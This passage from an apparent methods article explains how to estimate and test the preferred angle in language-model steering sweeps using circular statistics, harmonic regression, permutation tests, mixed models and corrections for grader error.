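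Mazurek and colleagues compared the vector length with the orientation index, which is the response at the best angle minus the response 90° away, divided by the response at the best angle. They simulated 100 noisy tuning curves at each of 21 levels of true selectivity, with ten trials per curve. For cells with no selectivity, the orientation index ranged up to about 0.5, while the vector length stayed near zero. Distinguishing cells with a true orientation index of 0.5 from cells at 0.6, with 95% confidence, took 16 cells per group using the orientation index and 9 using the vector length. Under the heavier noise of calcium imaging, which tracks neural activity through fluorescence, it took 100 cells per group using the orientation index and 43 using the vector length.

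Tzvetanov (2016), in *Commentary: Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, objects that all such indices depend on background rate, tuning width and amplitude, so a change in the index has no clear interpretation. He gives the example of two cells with identical peaks, 40 Hz high, on backgrounds of 10 and 30 Hz. Their vector lengths are 0.40 and 0.22. The vector length is the less noisy index, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the angle, so steering studies would do better to report A and m separately.

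The raw vectors can also be used to test whether the curve has a first harmonic. Mazurek and colleagues compute one vector per trial, from one response at each angle. They then use Hotelling's T² test, the two-dimensional version of the t-test, to check whether the average vector differs from zero. In 200,000 simulations of an untuned cell, the p-values were evenly spread, as they should be. With one vector per prompt instead of per trial, the test treats prompts as the independent units. Tzvetanov found that an F-test on a fitted curve detected tuning far more often, but his simulated cells followed the same type of curve that he fitted. The F-test also assumes that responses are independent, which they aren't when the same prompts are reused across angles.

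The vector sum gives the wrong angle for the highest point whenever the curve is lopsided. For the example curve, it gives 0°, but the true peak is at 30°. More data would reduce the standard error but not this 30° error. With 3,744 independent responses on a 36-angle grid, the standard error would be about 2°, so the estimate would be about 15 standard errors from the true peak.

The vector sum also fails on uneven or partial grids. Suppose an experimenter sweeps only from 0° to 180° in 10° steps and the behaviour doesn't depend on the angle. All the arrows lie in the upper half of the circle, so the vector sum gives a preferred angle of 90° with L = 0.60.

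### Harmonic regression

Least-squares regression avoids the problem with uneven grids because it estimates the baseline along with the wave. The one-harmonic version fits β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ. Chronobiologists call this cosinor and use the time of day in place of θ. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* fits the same equation to neurons in the motor cortex. Cornelissen notes that regression gives the same results as the discrete Fourier transform when the data are evenly spaced.

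One harmonic still returns 0° for the example curve. The remedy is to add more:

m(θ) = β₀ + Σₕ (aₕ cos hθ + bₕ sin hθ),  h = 1, …, H

This is still an ordinary linear regression, with 2H + 1 coefficients. The analyst then evaluates the fitted curve at, say, every tenth of a degree and takes the angle where it is highest. With H = 2, the fit recovers the example curve exactly and gives an estimate of 30°. Under the same assumptions as before, the standard error of this estimate would be about 1.7°.

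A test for lack of fit shows whether one harmonic is enough. It compares the scatter of the average scores around the fitted curve with the scatter of individual responses around their own averages. In Cornelissen's notation, with N responses at m angles and p harmonics, the statistic is

F = [SS(lack of fit) / (m − 1 − 2p)] / [SS(pure error) / (N − m)]

If the curve is adequate, F is close to 1. For a single cosine fitted to the example curve, with 104 independent responses at each of 36 angles, F would average about 7.6. Cornelissen describes a case in which a 24-hour cosine failed to fit a woman's blood pressure over seven days, and adding a 12-hour component corrected the lack of fit.

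Extra harmonics make the estimated peak less precise. If the true curve is a pure cosine and the grid is even, fitting H harmonics instead of one multiplies the standard error of the peak by √(1 + 4 + … + H²), which is 2.2 for two harmonics and 3.7 for three. High harmonics change quickly with angle, so small errors in their coefficients move the peak a long way. Gorczyca and Sefas (2024), in *On Weighted Trigonometric Regression for Suboptimal Designs in Circadian Biology Studies*, know of no circadian study that used more than three. Two or three are a sensible start for a steering sweep, unless the plot shows a sharp edge.

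For yes-or-no scores, logistic regression fits the same harmonics to the log-odds:

log[p(θ) / (1 − p(θ))] = β₀ + Σₕ (aₕ cos hθ + bₕ sin hθ)

The log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so a curve peaks at the same angle on both scales. With one harmonic, that angle is atan2(b₁, a₁). If the amplitude is large, even one harmonic on the log-odds scale can produce a probability curve with a flat top and steep sides, which a cosine on the probability scale cannot. The curve is still symmetric, and in the example it again peaks at 0°. The first-harmonic phase can differ between the two scales, so a report should state which scale it used.

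If every response on one half of the circle succeeds and every response on the other half fails, logistic regression has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because the likelihood keeps increasing as the coefficients grow. Software may then report a huge amplitude and a phase that depends on where the algorithm stopped. A small penalty on large coefficients keeps the estimates finite, but it doesn't show where each edge of the successful half lies between two neighbouring grid angles.

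### Curves with a single peak

If the behaviour appears in a narrow range of angles, a cosine is too wide and many harmonics are needed to build the peak. Neuroscientists often fit a curve with the shape of the von Mises density instead:

m(θ) = c + b exp(κ(cos(θ − μ) − 1))

Here μ is the preferred angle, b is the height of the peak above c, and κ sets the peak's width. The curve falls halfway back to c at an angle w from the peak, where cos w = 1 − (ln 2)/κ, so κ = 2 gives a half-width of 49°. When κ is close to zero, the curve is approximately a cosine.

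The preferred angle now enters the formula non-linearly, so software has to search for the best fit, and the search can go wrong. Mazurek and colleagues fitted a similar curve with two Gaussian peaks on opposite sides of the circle. Without constraints, the fits sometimes squeezed a very thin peak through two data points or placed a peak far above any measured response. They therefore require the width parameter σ to be at least half the angle step, the baseline to lie between −M and M, where M is the largest response, and the peak heights to lie between 0 and 3M. They start the search at the measured angle with the largest response, try five initial widths, and keep the best fit. Errors in the preferred angle were still large when the true selectivity was low, so they report an angle only for cells that pass the T² test.

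The estimate also depends on whether the analyst fits the curve to raw data or to summaries of it. *Direct Estimation of Firing Rates from Calcium Imaging Data* (2016) compared fitting a von Mises curve directly to the recordings with estimating firing rates first and fitting the curve to their averages. The direct fit was more reliable when there were less than five minutes of data. In a sweep with yes-or-no scores, the direct approach is to fit the individual responses with a binomial likelihood. Fitting smoothed or rescaled percentages works less well, especially when some angles have fewer valid responses than others.

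The von Mises curve assumes symmetry, which fails for a plateau with one gradual side and one steep side. Two alternatives relax this. *Attention amplifies neural representations of changes in sensory input* replaces the angle from the peak, d = θ − μ, with d + s(cos d − 1), where s controls the skew. The peak stays at μ. Abston, Larriba and Fernández (2026), in *CircaFMM*, keep the cosine but let the angle run at an uneven speed:

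m(θ) = M + A cos(β + 2 arctan(ω tan((θ − α)/2)))

The curve is an ordinary cosine at ω = 1, and smaller values of ω make it narrower or more lopsided. The preferred angle is the curve's highest point, which is at α − 2 arctan(tan(β/2)/ω) rather than at α.

Abston and colleagues found that a test based on their curve detected asymmetric rhythms more often than the cosinor F-test, but they generated those rhythms from their own model, which favours their test. They also report that small values of ω can produce spikes that fit noise, so they add a penalty to discourage this. Like the von Mises curve, their curve allows only one peak, so a fit can miss a second peak in the data.

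### Periodic smoothers

A smoother makes no commitment to a particular shape. The simplest periodic version estimates the curve at θ by a weighted average of the scores, with more weight on nearby angles:

m̂(θ) = Σ wₖYₖ / Σ wₖ,  wₖ = exp(κ cos(θₖ − θ))

A large κ uses only the closest angles and follows every bump, while a small κ averages over most of the circle. Alonso-Pena, Gijbels and Crujeiras (2022) extend this method to yes-or-no data in *A general framework for circular local likelihood regression*. Around each θ, they fit β₀ + β₁ sin(θₖ − θ) to the log-odds with the same weights, and β₀ estimates the log-odds at θ. β₁ estimates the slope (*Nonparametric tests for circular regression*), so the curve peaks where β₁ changes from positive to negative.

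The difficulty is choosing κ. Alonso-Pena and colleagues simulated 500 datasets for each of several curves and sample sizes, and chose κ either by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out responses, or by a rule that minimises an estimate of the error. Neither method was consistently better for yes-or-no data. If prompts are reused, cross-validation should hold out whole prompts. In one yes-or-no example, the integrated squared error, relative to the size of the curve on the log-odds scale, fell from 9% with 70 responses to 3% with 250 and 0.7% with 1,500.

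Smoothing also moves a lopsided peak. On a fine, even grid, the weighted average multiplies the h-th harmonic by Iₕ(κ)/I₀(κ), a ratio of modified Bessel functions. As κ falls, this ratio shrinks faster for higher harmonics, so the peak of the smoothed curve moves from the unsmoothed peak towards the first-harmonic phase. A periodic spline, which joins cubic pieces so that the curve and its slope match at 0° and 360°, has a similar effect because its penalty on curvature multiplies the h-th harmonic by roughly 1/(1 + λh⁴), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

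The following table applies the estimators to noise-free values of the example curve. The grid has 10° steps except where stated.

| Estimator | Angle returned |
|---|---|
| Best grid angle | 30° |
| Best grid angle, 45° steps | 45° |
| Vector sum | 0° |
| One harmonic, least squares or logistic | 0° |
| Two harmonics, least squares | 30° |
| Von Mises curve, least squares | 0° |
| Kernel smoother, κ = 2 | 20° |
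| Kernel smoother, κ = 10 | 28° |

The von Mises curve does no better than the vector sum because its best fit here has κ close to zero, where it becomes a cosine. That fit explains 80% of the variation between angles. If the analyst fixed κ at 1, the share would drop by only 0.3 percentage points, but the estimated angle would move to 13°. A good overall fit therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the peak. Plotting the residuals of the average scores would reveal the problem, since they follow a clear wave with two cycles.

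### How many angles a sweep needs

A grid of K evenly spaced angles can separate the harmonics below K/2. This follows from two identities that hold at every grid angle θₖ = 360°k/K:

cos((K − h)θₖ) = cos(hθₖ),  sin((K − h)θₖ) = −sin(hθₖ)

Harmonic K − h thus produces the same scores on the grid as a mirrored copy of harmonic h. Repeating the measurements at the same angles cannot undo this aliasing. *Two-Stage Trigonometric Regression for Modeling Circadian Rhythms* (2025) states that fitting H harmonics by regression requires more than 2H distinct measurement points. Eight angles can therefore separate up to three harmonics, and 36 can separate up to 17.

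On a coarse grid, the second harmonic of the example curve can go undetected or shift the fitted peak. At 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, sin 2θ is zero, so the four rates are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. These lie exactly on 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ, which peaks at 0°, and nothing in the data indicates that the true peak is at 30°. At 0°, 120° and 240°, sin 2θ equals −sin θ, so the fit is 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ − 0.15 sin θ. This peaks at 333°, although the curve peaks at 30° and its first harmonic peaks at 0°.

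Something similar may have happened in research on the motor cortex. *Neural Coding of Movement Direction in the Healthy Human Brain* reports that the early papers describing neurons as cosine-tuned typically tested eight movement directions. A later study of monkeys tested 20, and most neurons had much narrower peaks, with half-widths most often around 50°, compared with 90° for a cosine.

Both fields offer recommendations on how many angles and trials to use. Cornelissen mentions a convention of at least six time points per cycle, which is enough for two harmonics. In simulations by Mazurek and colleagues, the minimum for a decent measure of direction selectivity was 45° steps with eight trials, or 22.5° steps with four. Fitting a curve required 22.5° steps with six to eight trials. Tzvetanov adds that 22.5° steps put only two or three data points on a peak with a full width of 45° or less,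 too few to fit a curve with four parameters. The spacing advice also applies to steering because the step size needed depends only on the width of the peak, but the trial counts don't transfer directly because yes-or-no scores are noisier than most firing rates. Vu and Nguyen's 10° steps are small enough for any broad arc, and testing more prompts at fewer angles might make better use of their compute.

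An experimenter who can run only a few angles per prompt can avoid most aliasing by giving each prompt's grid its own random offset. One prompt might run at 7°, 97°, 187° and 277° and the next at 52°, 142°, 232° and 322°. Together, 104 prompts would cover the whole circle with only 416 responses. *Irregular time series in astronomy and the use of the Lomb-Scargle periodogram* (2013) explains that irregular sampling drastically reduces aliasing and makes it possible to identify much faster cycles than an even grid of the same size could. The design also remains balanced because each prompt's own angles stay evenly spaced. However, no single angle has an average over all prompts, so the plot has to show a fitted curve.

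Unevenly spaced measurements can make a rhythm harder to detect. Gorczyca and Sefas compare three rhythms with the same amplitude but different peak times, measured at times that cluster around one point of the cycle. With N measurements, the test statistic for a rhythm is 0.71N if the measurements cluster around its peak and 0.89N if they cluster halfway between peak and trough. With even spacing, it is N in every case. Adding angles around a suspected peak is therefore an inefficient way to show that the behaviour depends on the angle, although it helps to trace the shape of the peak.

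On an uneven grid, the phase of a one-harmonic fit to a lopsided curve also depends on which angles the experimenter chose. Gorczyca and Sefas recommend weighting each measurement by the inverse of the local sampling density, and Abston and colleagues do the same. With a large sample and no large gaps in the grid, the weighted fit gives the first-harmonic phase of the full curve.

Weighting the responses cannot make up for a missing half of the circle. If the same number of responses covers only 0° to 180°, the sine term is hard to distinguish from the baseline, and its coefficient has about five times the variance it would have on a full grid. Any fitted peak between 180° and 360° is then extrapolated from the assumed formula, because no responses were measured there.

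## Differences between prompts, repeated generations and graders

The standard errors so far assumed that responses were independent. In a real sweep, each prompt supplies a response at every angle, so 3,744 scores may come from 104 prompts. Some prompts invite a cheerful answer at any angle, and steering works better on some prompts than on others. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors with a positive average effect can have a negligible or counterproductive effect on individual inputs.

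### Which observations are independent

To draw conclusions about everyday requests in general, an experimenter has to treat the prompts as a sample of such requests. The independent unit is then the prompt, or the underlying request if several prompts are rewordings of it. If the conclusions concern only the 104 prompts on the list, the prompts are fixed, and the only randomness comes from generating and grading the text.

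The amount of randomness in generation depends on decoding, the rule for picking each next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeating a prompt at the same angle returns the same text, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding, and adds no information. Sampled decoding draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so repeats with fresh random seeds are independent draws for that prompt and angle. Reusing one seed at every angle makes the draws at different angles dependent.

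Repeats reduce the noise within each prompt but leave the differences between prompts untouched. Let pᵢ be the success rate of prompt i at a given angle. With N prompts and r generations per prompt, the average score at that angle has the variance

Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(Nr)

Suppose half the prompts succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The variance between prompts is then 0.16, and the average variance within a prompt is 0.09. With 104 prompts, the standard error of the mean success rate is 0.049 with one generation per prompt and 0.040 with ten, and more repeats cannot bring it below 0.039. Treating the 1,040 responses from ten repeats as independent would incorrectly give 0.016. Running 208 prompts once each gives 0.035 with a fifth as many responses.

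Reusing prompts across angles also lets researchers compare each prompt with itself, which removes variation in how cheerful the answers to different prompts are overall. A prompt that gets cheerful answers at every angle raises the whole curve without changing its shape.

Grading, like decoding, can be deterministic or random. A string match always gives the same text the same score, while a language model that samples its verdicts may give it different scores. Averaging five grades of one response makes its score steadier but adds no new observations. Graders also make systematic errors, which do not average out over prompts or repeats.

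### One vector per prompt

The simplest valid analysis has two stages. The first fits a cosine to each prompt's scores, which gives prompt i its own cosine and sine coefficients, aᵢ and bᵢ.

The second stage treats the vectors zᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ) as a sample of N independent observations and tests whether their true mean is (0, 0). Chronobiologists call this the population-mean cosinor. *Diurnal oscillations of MRI metrics in the brains of male participants*, for example, fits a daily rhythm to each person's data, averages the coefficients across people and tests both averages together.

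The test is Hotelling's T², with z̄ for the mean vector and S for the sample covariance matrix of the zᵢ:

T² = N z̄ᵀ S⁻¹ z̄,  p = (1 + T²/(N − 1))^(−(N − 2)/2)

This is the same as the F-test with 2 and N − 2 degrees of freedom that Cornelissen gives. Suppose 20 prompts have a mean vector of (0.12, 0.09), with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate and no correlation between the coordinates. T² is then 20 × (0.0144 + 0.0081)/0.04 = 11.25, and p is 0.015. The direction of the mean vector, 37°, estimates the shared preferred angle, and its length, 0.15, estimates the shared amplitude.

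Each prompt contributes a single vector, so its 36 scores can depend on one another to any degree without causing the false positives that the Rayleigh test produces on pooled successes. The test does assume that the prompts are a random sample and that their vectors are roughly normal. The normality assumption matters little with a hundred prompts but could matter with ten.

Averaging the prompts' amplitudes instead of their vectors biases the result upward, because an amplitude can't be negative and noise alone produces a positive one. If a prompt's answers are coin tosses at all 36 angles, its fitted amplitude averages about 0.15. The mean vector of 20 such prompts has an average length of about 0.03, because the vectors point in random directions and mostly cancel. Baker (2021), in *Statistical analysis of periodic data in neuroscience*, warns that comparing amplitudes with zero inflates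 the false-positive rate and recommends testing the two coefficients together.

Baker also examines a simplified statistic, T²circ, which assumes that the two coefficients are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It has more power than ordinary T² in small samples but no advantage above 32 observations, and its false-positive rate can almost double when the assumption fails. For example, if some prompts respond near 20° and others near 200°, their vectors form a cloud stretched along that axis, which violates the assumption. Steering could easily produce such data, so ordinary T² is the safer default.

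### When prompts disagree about the angle

A T² result close to zero can mean that the angle has no effect or that the prompts prefer different angles. Zoefel, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *How to test for phasic modulation of neural and behavioural responses*, faced the same ambiguity in studies of whether perception depends on the phase of brain waves, where people often differ in their preferred phase. They simulated experiments with 20 participants, each with a randomly chosen preferred phase. Their recommended method regresses each participant's responses on the cosine and sine of the phase, then combines the resulting p-values with Fisher's method:

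−2 Σ ln pᵢ, compared with a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom

Fisher's method combines the prompts' individual p-values to test whether the angle affects any prompt. With sampled decoding, a significant Fisher result alongside a weak T² result suggests that the angle affects the scores but that the best angle differs between prompts. Fisher's method is of little use with greedy decoding, because a score change between two angles that reappears on every rerun already shows that the angle affects that prompt. Neighbouring angles also often yield similar texts, which would make the individual p-values too small.

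Rotating each prompt's curve so that its highest point sits at 0°, then averaging the curves, creates a peak even when the angle has no effect. If every answer in a 36-angle sweep is a coin toss, the aligned average is practically 100% at 0° and 49% everywhere else. Researchers who align data this way have to discard the aligned point, which reduces statistical power. Zoefel and colleagues measured sensitivity by d′, the distance in standard-deviation units between a test's true-positive and false-positive rates. It averaged 2.89 for the best aligned methods and 3.79 for the best regression methods.

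### Shifting each prompt's curve at random

A permutation test for a shared angle doesn't assume normality and works with any summary of the sweep. Walter, Wright and Nobel (2014), in *Consistent Testing for Recurrent Genomic Aberrations*, analyse a version for finding places in the genome where many tumours share an abnormality. They arrange the data with one row per tumour and shift each row by its own random amount, so that values that fall off one end reappear at the other.

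In an angle sweep, each row is a prompt's 36 scores. The analyst first computes a statistic from the real data, such as the length of z̄ or the highest average score at any angle. The next step is to shift every row by its own random multiple of 10°, wrapping around at 360°, and to recompute the statistic. After M rounds of shifting,

p = (1 + number of shifted statistics at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M)

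*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves that p-values of this form are valid for suitably drawn sets of permutations. Using the highest average also corrects for multiple comparisons, because the maximum is taken over all 36 angles in every shifted dataset too. The highest average is a good statistic for narrow peaks, but the length of z̄ is better for broad ones.

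Under the null hypothesis, each prompt's curve has its own shape, but its position on the circle is random and independent of the others. Shifting a curve preserves the prompt's success rate and the width of its successful arc, whereas shuffling the individual scores within a prompt would break up the arc. In the earlier example of 18-angle arcs in random positions, shuffled successes give a much shorter total vector than intact arcs, so a shuffling test would falsely detect a shared preferred angle in 81% of such experiments, compared with 5% for the shift test.

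The test requires an even grid around the whole circle. *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics* (2019) explains that wrapping data with real edges breaks their correlation structure and produces too many false positives. A sweep from 0° to 180° has such edges, unlike a full sweep.

Having few curves to shift is another difficulty. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that small shifts of a smooth signal leave it partly aligned, so short recordings yield too few independent shifts. The curves from 104 prompts are very unlikely to stay aligned by chance when each is shifted separately, but two prompts allow only 36 relative shifts, many of which leave broad curves overlapping.

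Rotate-by sweeps need extra care because 0° is the unsteered model for every prompt. If rotation in any direction damages the text, all the curves will have a peak or trough near 0°, and the test will correctly detect a shared angle. That result would not be evidence that one direction of rotation works better than another.

### A mixed logistic model

A mixed model estimates the shared curve and the differences between prompts in a single fit. For yes-or-no scores, it is

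log[pᵢ(θ)/(1 − pᵢ(θ))] = (β₀ + u₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + u₁ᵢ) cos θ + (β₂ + u₂ᵢ) sin θ

The β coefficients describe a typical prompt. The three u terms are prompt i's deviations from it, assumed to be normally distributed with mean zero and an unknown covariance matrix. Prompt i therefore has its own amplitude, √((β₁ + u₁ᵢ)² + (β₂ + u₂ᵢ)²), and its own preferred angle, atan2(β₂ + u₂ᵢ, β₁ + u₁ᵢ). Testing β₁ = β₂ = 0 is the log-odds counterpart of the T² test.

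The R package *cosinoRmixedeffects* fits the model to continuous scores, such as ratings. For yes-or-no scores, analysts can use *GLMMcosinor*. According to documentation from rOpenSci, which reviews R packages, *GLMMcosinor* supports link functions and handles the random terms with a Laplace approximation, which replaces a difficult integral with a normal-shaped one.

Mixed models are most useful when prompts have few responses or unequal numbers of them, as in a design that gives each prompt four randomly offset angles. The model pulls the noisy estimates from prompts with little data towards the average. However, it assumes that a prompt's responses are independent once its u terms are known, and greedy decoding often breaks this assumption by producing unbroken runs of successes. If a cosine perfectly separates every prompt's successes from its failures, the estimated variances can become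 very large, and the two-stage analysis is more dependable.

The curve for a typical prompt also differs from the average over prompts. If a typical prompt's log-odds of success are 3 cos θ, its success rate peaks at 95%. If the prompts' baselines vary with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the average success rate peaks at only about 87%. A plot of raw averages will therefore look flatter than the fitted curve for a typical prompt, even when the model is correct.

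### How averaging hides peaks under rotate-by steering

A spread in starting angles flattens a single cosine in a rotate-by sweep, as the earlier formula with R̄ showed, and it flattens higher harmonics too. Let αᵢ be prompt i's starting angle, and suppose again that only the final in-plane angle matters. If the k-th harmonic of the prompts' shared response curve is Aₖ cos k(θ − θₖ), the average over prompts contains

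Aₖ [Cₖ cos k(φ − θₖ) − Sₖ sin k(φ − θₖ)]

where Cₖ is the average of cos kαᵢ and Sₖ is the average of sin kαᵢ. Together they form the k-th trigonometric moment of the starting angles. The averaged harmonic has the amplitude ρₖAₖ, where ρₖ = √(Cₖ² + Sₖ²). For k = 1, ρₖ is the mean resultant length. Higher harmonics usually shrink more, because a given spread in starting angles covers a larger part of their shorter cycles.

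If the starting angles follow a von Mises distribution with concentration κ, then ρₖ = Iₖ(κ)/I₀(κ), with the following values:

| κ | First harmonic | Second harmonic | Third harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

A kernel smoother with the same κ also shrinks each harmonic by these factors. A rotate-by sweep over such prompts therefore gives a smoothed version of the underlying curve, and running more angles or prompts does not remove the smoothing.

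This smoothing can erase a second peak. A curve of the form m + a cos θ + b cos 2θ, with a and b positive, has a second peak at 180° whenever b is more than a/4. At κ = 2, the average keeps that peak only if b is more than 0.58a. Take

0.5 + 0.3 cos θ + 0.16 cos 2θ

Each prompt's success rate is 96% at its own starting angle, falls to 27% about 118° away, and rises again to 36% at 180° away. If the starting angles follow a von Mises distribution centred on 0° with κ = 2, the success rate averaged over prompts is 0.5 + 0.21 cos φ + 0.05 cos 2φ. This average falls steadily from 76% at 0° to 34% at 180°, so it doesn't show the second peak that every prompt has.

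The remedy is to record each prompt's starting angle αᵢ and plot its scores against the final angle φ + αᵢ as well as against φ. If the final angle drives the behaviour, the realigned curves should agree better, and the mean of their first-harmonic vectors should be longer. This realignment does not create an artificial peak, as aligning on each prompt's highest score would, because the starting angles come from unsteered activations. Realignment only partly undoes the smoothing, since the tokens within a prompt also start at different angles.

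### Whether prompts have their own sensitive sectors

Rotate-to steering removes the spread in starting angles, but the best final angle may still differ between prompts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that this variation is a basic feature of how models represent concepts. In their account, each prompt has a central axis leading towards the target concept and a plane perpendicular to it. The angle of the steering vector's component in that plane, called the phase, determines whether the vector helps or hinders the concept. They call the favourable ranges of phase "sensitive sectors".

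To map these sectors, they optimised steering vectors of 20 lengths for each prompt, so that a target text became likely and the original answer unlikely. The first principal component of these vectors became the axis, and the next two spanned the plane. At each position along the axis, they added in-plane vectors at 30 phases and 5 magnitudes and recorded the loss, which is lower when steering works better. This is an angle sweep, though it adds vectors instead of rotating activations. The plane differs from prompt to prompt, so 40° for one prompt doesn't correspond to 40° for another.

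As a control, Gao and colleagues repeated the procedure in one model, Gemma-2B-IT, with random directions in place of the optimised ones:

| Measure | Optimised directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 38.72 | 39.80 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 3.43 | 1.16 |
| Range of the mean loss along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Range of the mean loss across phases | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The range across phases is the highest of 30 averages minus the lowest, so it is positive unless all 30 are equal. The range of 0.51 in the optimised plane is therefore informative only when compared with 0.07. The loss varied more with phase in the optimised plane, but the standard deviation was also three times as large there. Scaling 0.07 up by that factor would give 0.21. The observed 0.51 is still more than twice this, which hints at additional dependence on phase. Gao and colleagues report no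 confidence intervals or test for the difference, so its reliability is unknown.

Even a reliable difference would be weak evidence that sectors are a distinct structure. If the loss has any slope within the plane, a small vector of length r at phase φ changes it by about rg cos(φ − φ₀), where g is the steepness of the slope and φ₀ is the phase at which the loss rises fastest. A simple linear account therefore also predicts that one half of the circle will be better than the other. The control also replaced both the axis and the plane. Randomising only the plane, while keeping the optimised axis, would isolate the effect of phase. Gao and colleagues' plots are more persuasive, because the good and bad phases stay in similar places as steering moves along the axis in the examples they present.

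For every pair of prompts, Gao and colleagues also compared the cosine similarity of the two difference vectors with the gap between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. Across pairs pooled from all concepts, the correlation was −0.034, so vector similarity was almost no help in predicting whether two prompts would need similar steering strengths. They take this as evidence that one cannot infer the sensitive sector from the difference vector.

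The correlation doesn't establish that, because the comparison used only the strength at which steering began to work, not the sectors. Noise in that threshold would also push the correlation towards zero. The reported p-value, above 0.05, is also hard to interpret because the pairs are not independent. Fifty prompts form 1,225 pairs, and each prompt appears in 49 of them. A more direct test would be to sweep all the prompts in one common plane and check whether prompts with similar difference vectors have similar preferred angles.

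### Grader error

A grader's sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it marks a true success as a success, and its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it marks a true failure as a failure. If both are the same at every angle, the graded success rate g(θ) is related to the true rate m(θ) by the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language-model graders:

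g(θ) = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1) m(θ)

The factor q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. If J is positive, constant error rates flatten the curve without moving its peak. For example, if q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, J is 0.6, and a true rate that ranges from 20% to 80% appears to range from 42% to 78%.

Solving the equation for m(θ) gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also derives:

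m(θ) = (g(θ) + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction restores the curve's height but amplifies the noise by the same factor. It needs human labels to estimate q₀ and q₁. For a graded rate of 30% and the error rates above, Lee and colleagues found that a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 human-labelled responses, even with unlimited graded ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates by redrawing the sensitivity and specificity each time it resamples its independent units, which are scientific papers.

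Error that varies with the angle is more serious because it can move the peak. A string match that looks for refusal phrases has this weakness. Incoherent text contains no such phrase, so the match counts it as compliance, and incoherence may be common at some angles and rare at others. Suppose the true success rate is 0.3 + 0.2 cos θ, and a further share of responses, 0.2 + 0.2 sin θ, are incoherent but receive a success score. The graded rate is

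0.5 + 0.2 cos θ + 0.2 sin θ = 0.5 + 0.28 cos(θ − 45°)

The peak has moved from 0° to 45°, and the amplitude has grown from 0.20 to 0.28. At the apparent best angle, 34% of the responses are incoherent. Adding prompts would make the estimated angle more precise but would not correct the error in it.

Giving incoherent text its own category removes much of this problem. Gao and colleagues' grader classified each response as normal, showing the target concept, or corrupted. It agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 responses. This pooled figure doesn't show whether agreement was equally good at every phase, which matters for locating a peak.

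*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison can rank two models in the wrong order when grading accuracy differs between them. Two models answered biology questions, and the first was truly more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. One grader had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, and its raw scores put the first model 12.7 points behind. Applying a single Rogan–Gladen correction to both models widened that false deficit to 33.0 points. Separate corrections gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the grader's scores to reduce their noise, correctly put the first model ahead but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points.

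The outputs of a model steered at 0° and at 180° can differ as much as those of two separate models. Human labels for an angle sweep should therefore cover the whole circle, with enough near the apparent peak and trough to estimate q₀ and q₁ separately in each region. If J differs clearly between regions, a single correction for the whole sweep is unreliable. If J is close to zero in any region, the grader needs to be replaced before anyone interprets the peak.

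## Confidence intervals for the preferred angle and for the score reached there

Both the preferred angle and the score the model reaches there need a margin of error. For a smooth curve, the margin on the angle depends mainly on how large the steering effect is compared with the noise. The score also tends to be too high when the experimenter chose the angle because it scored well.

### The standard error of a first-harmonic phase

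Take an even grid of K angles, and suppose for now that the average scores have independent errors, each with standard error σ. The cosine coefficient of the fitted wave is β₁ = (2/K) Σ Yₖ cos θₖ, so its variance is (4/K²) σ² Σ cos² θₖ. The sum equals K/2, and the same holds for the sine coefficient β₂, so both have the standard error

se = σ√(2/K)

The two errors are also uncorrelated. The preferred angle is atan2(β₂, β₁), and the delta method finds its standard error by treating this function as a straight line near the estimate. The function's slopes with respect to β₁ and β₂ are −β₂/A² and β₁/A², where A = √(β₁² + β₂²) is the amplitude. The variance of the angle is therefore about (β₂² se² + β₁² se²)/A⁴ = se²/A², and its standard error in radians is

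SE(θ̂) ≈ se/A = σ√(2/K)/A

If the coefficients are drawn as an arrow of length A, a sideways error of size se at the tip turns the arrow by about se/A. *Sampling Properties of the Spectrum and Coherency of Sequences of Action Potentials* gives the same ratio for phases estimated from the firing of neurons. The derivation in *A mixed effects cosinor modelling framework for circadian gene expression* (2024) should be checked before it is copied, because the slopes printed in its appendix have A in the denominator instead of A², which would make the standard error independent of the amplitude.

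On an uneven grid, the two coefficients can have different variances, v₁ and v₂, and a covariance c. Cornelissen gives the general formula, which in the notation used here is

SE(θ̂) ≈ √(v₁ sin² θ̂ − 2c sin θ̂ cos θ̂ + v₂ cos² θ̂)/A

When a fitted curve has several harmonics, the delta method estimates the standard error of the peak's angle by dividing the standard error of the fitted slope at the peak by the absolute value of the second derivative there. This gives the standard error of 1.7° for the peak of the two-harmonic fit to the earlier lopsided curve. A flatter peak has a smaller second derivative, so its location is less certain.

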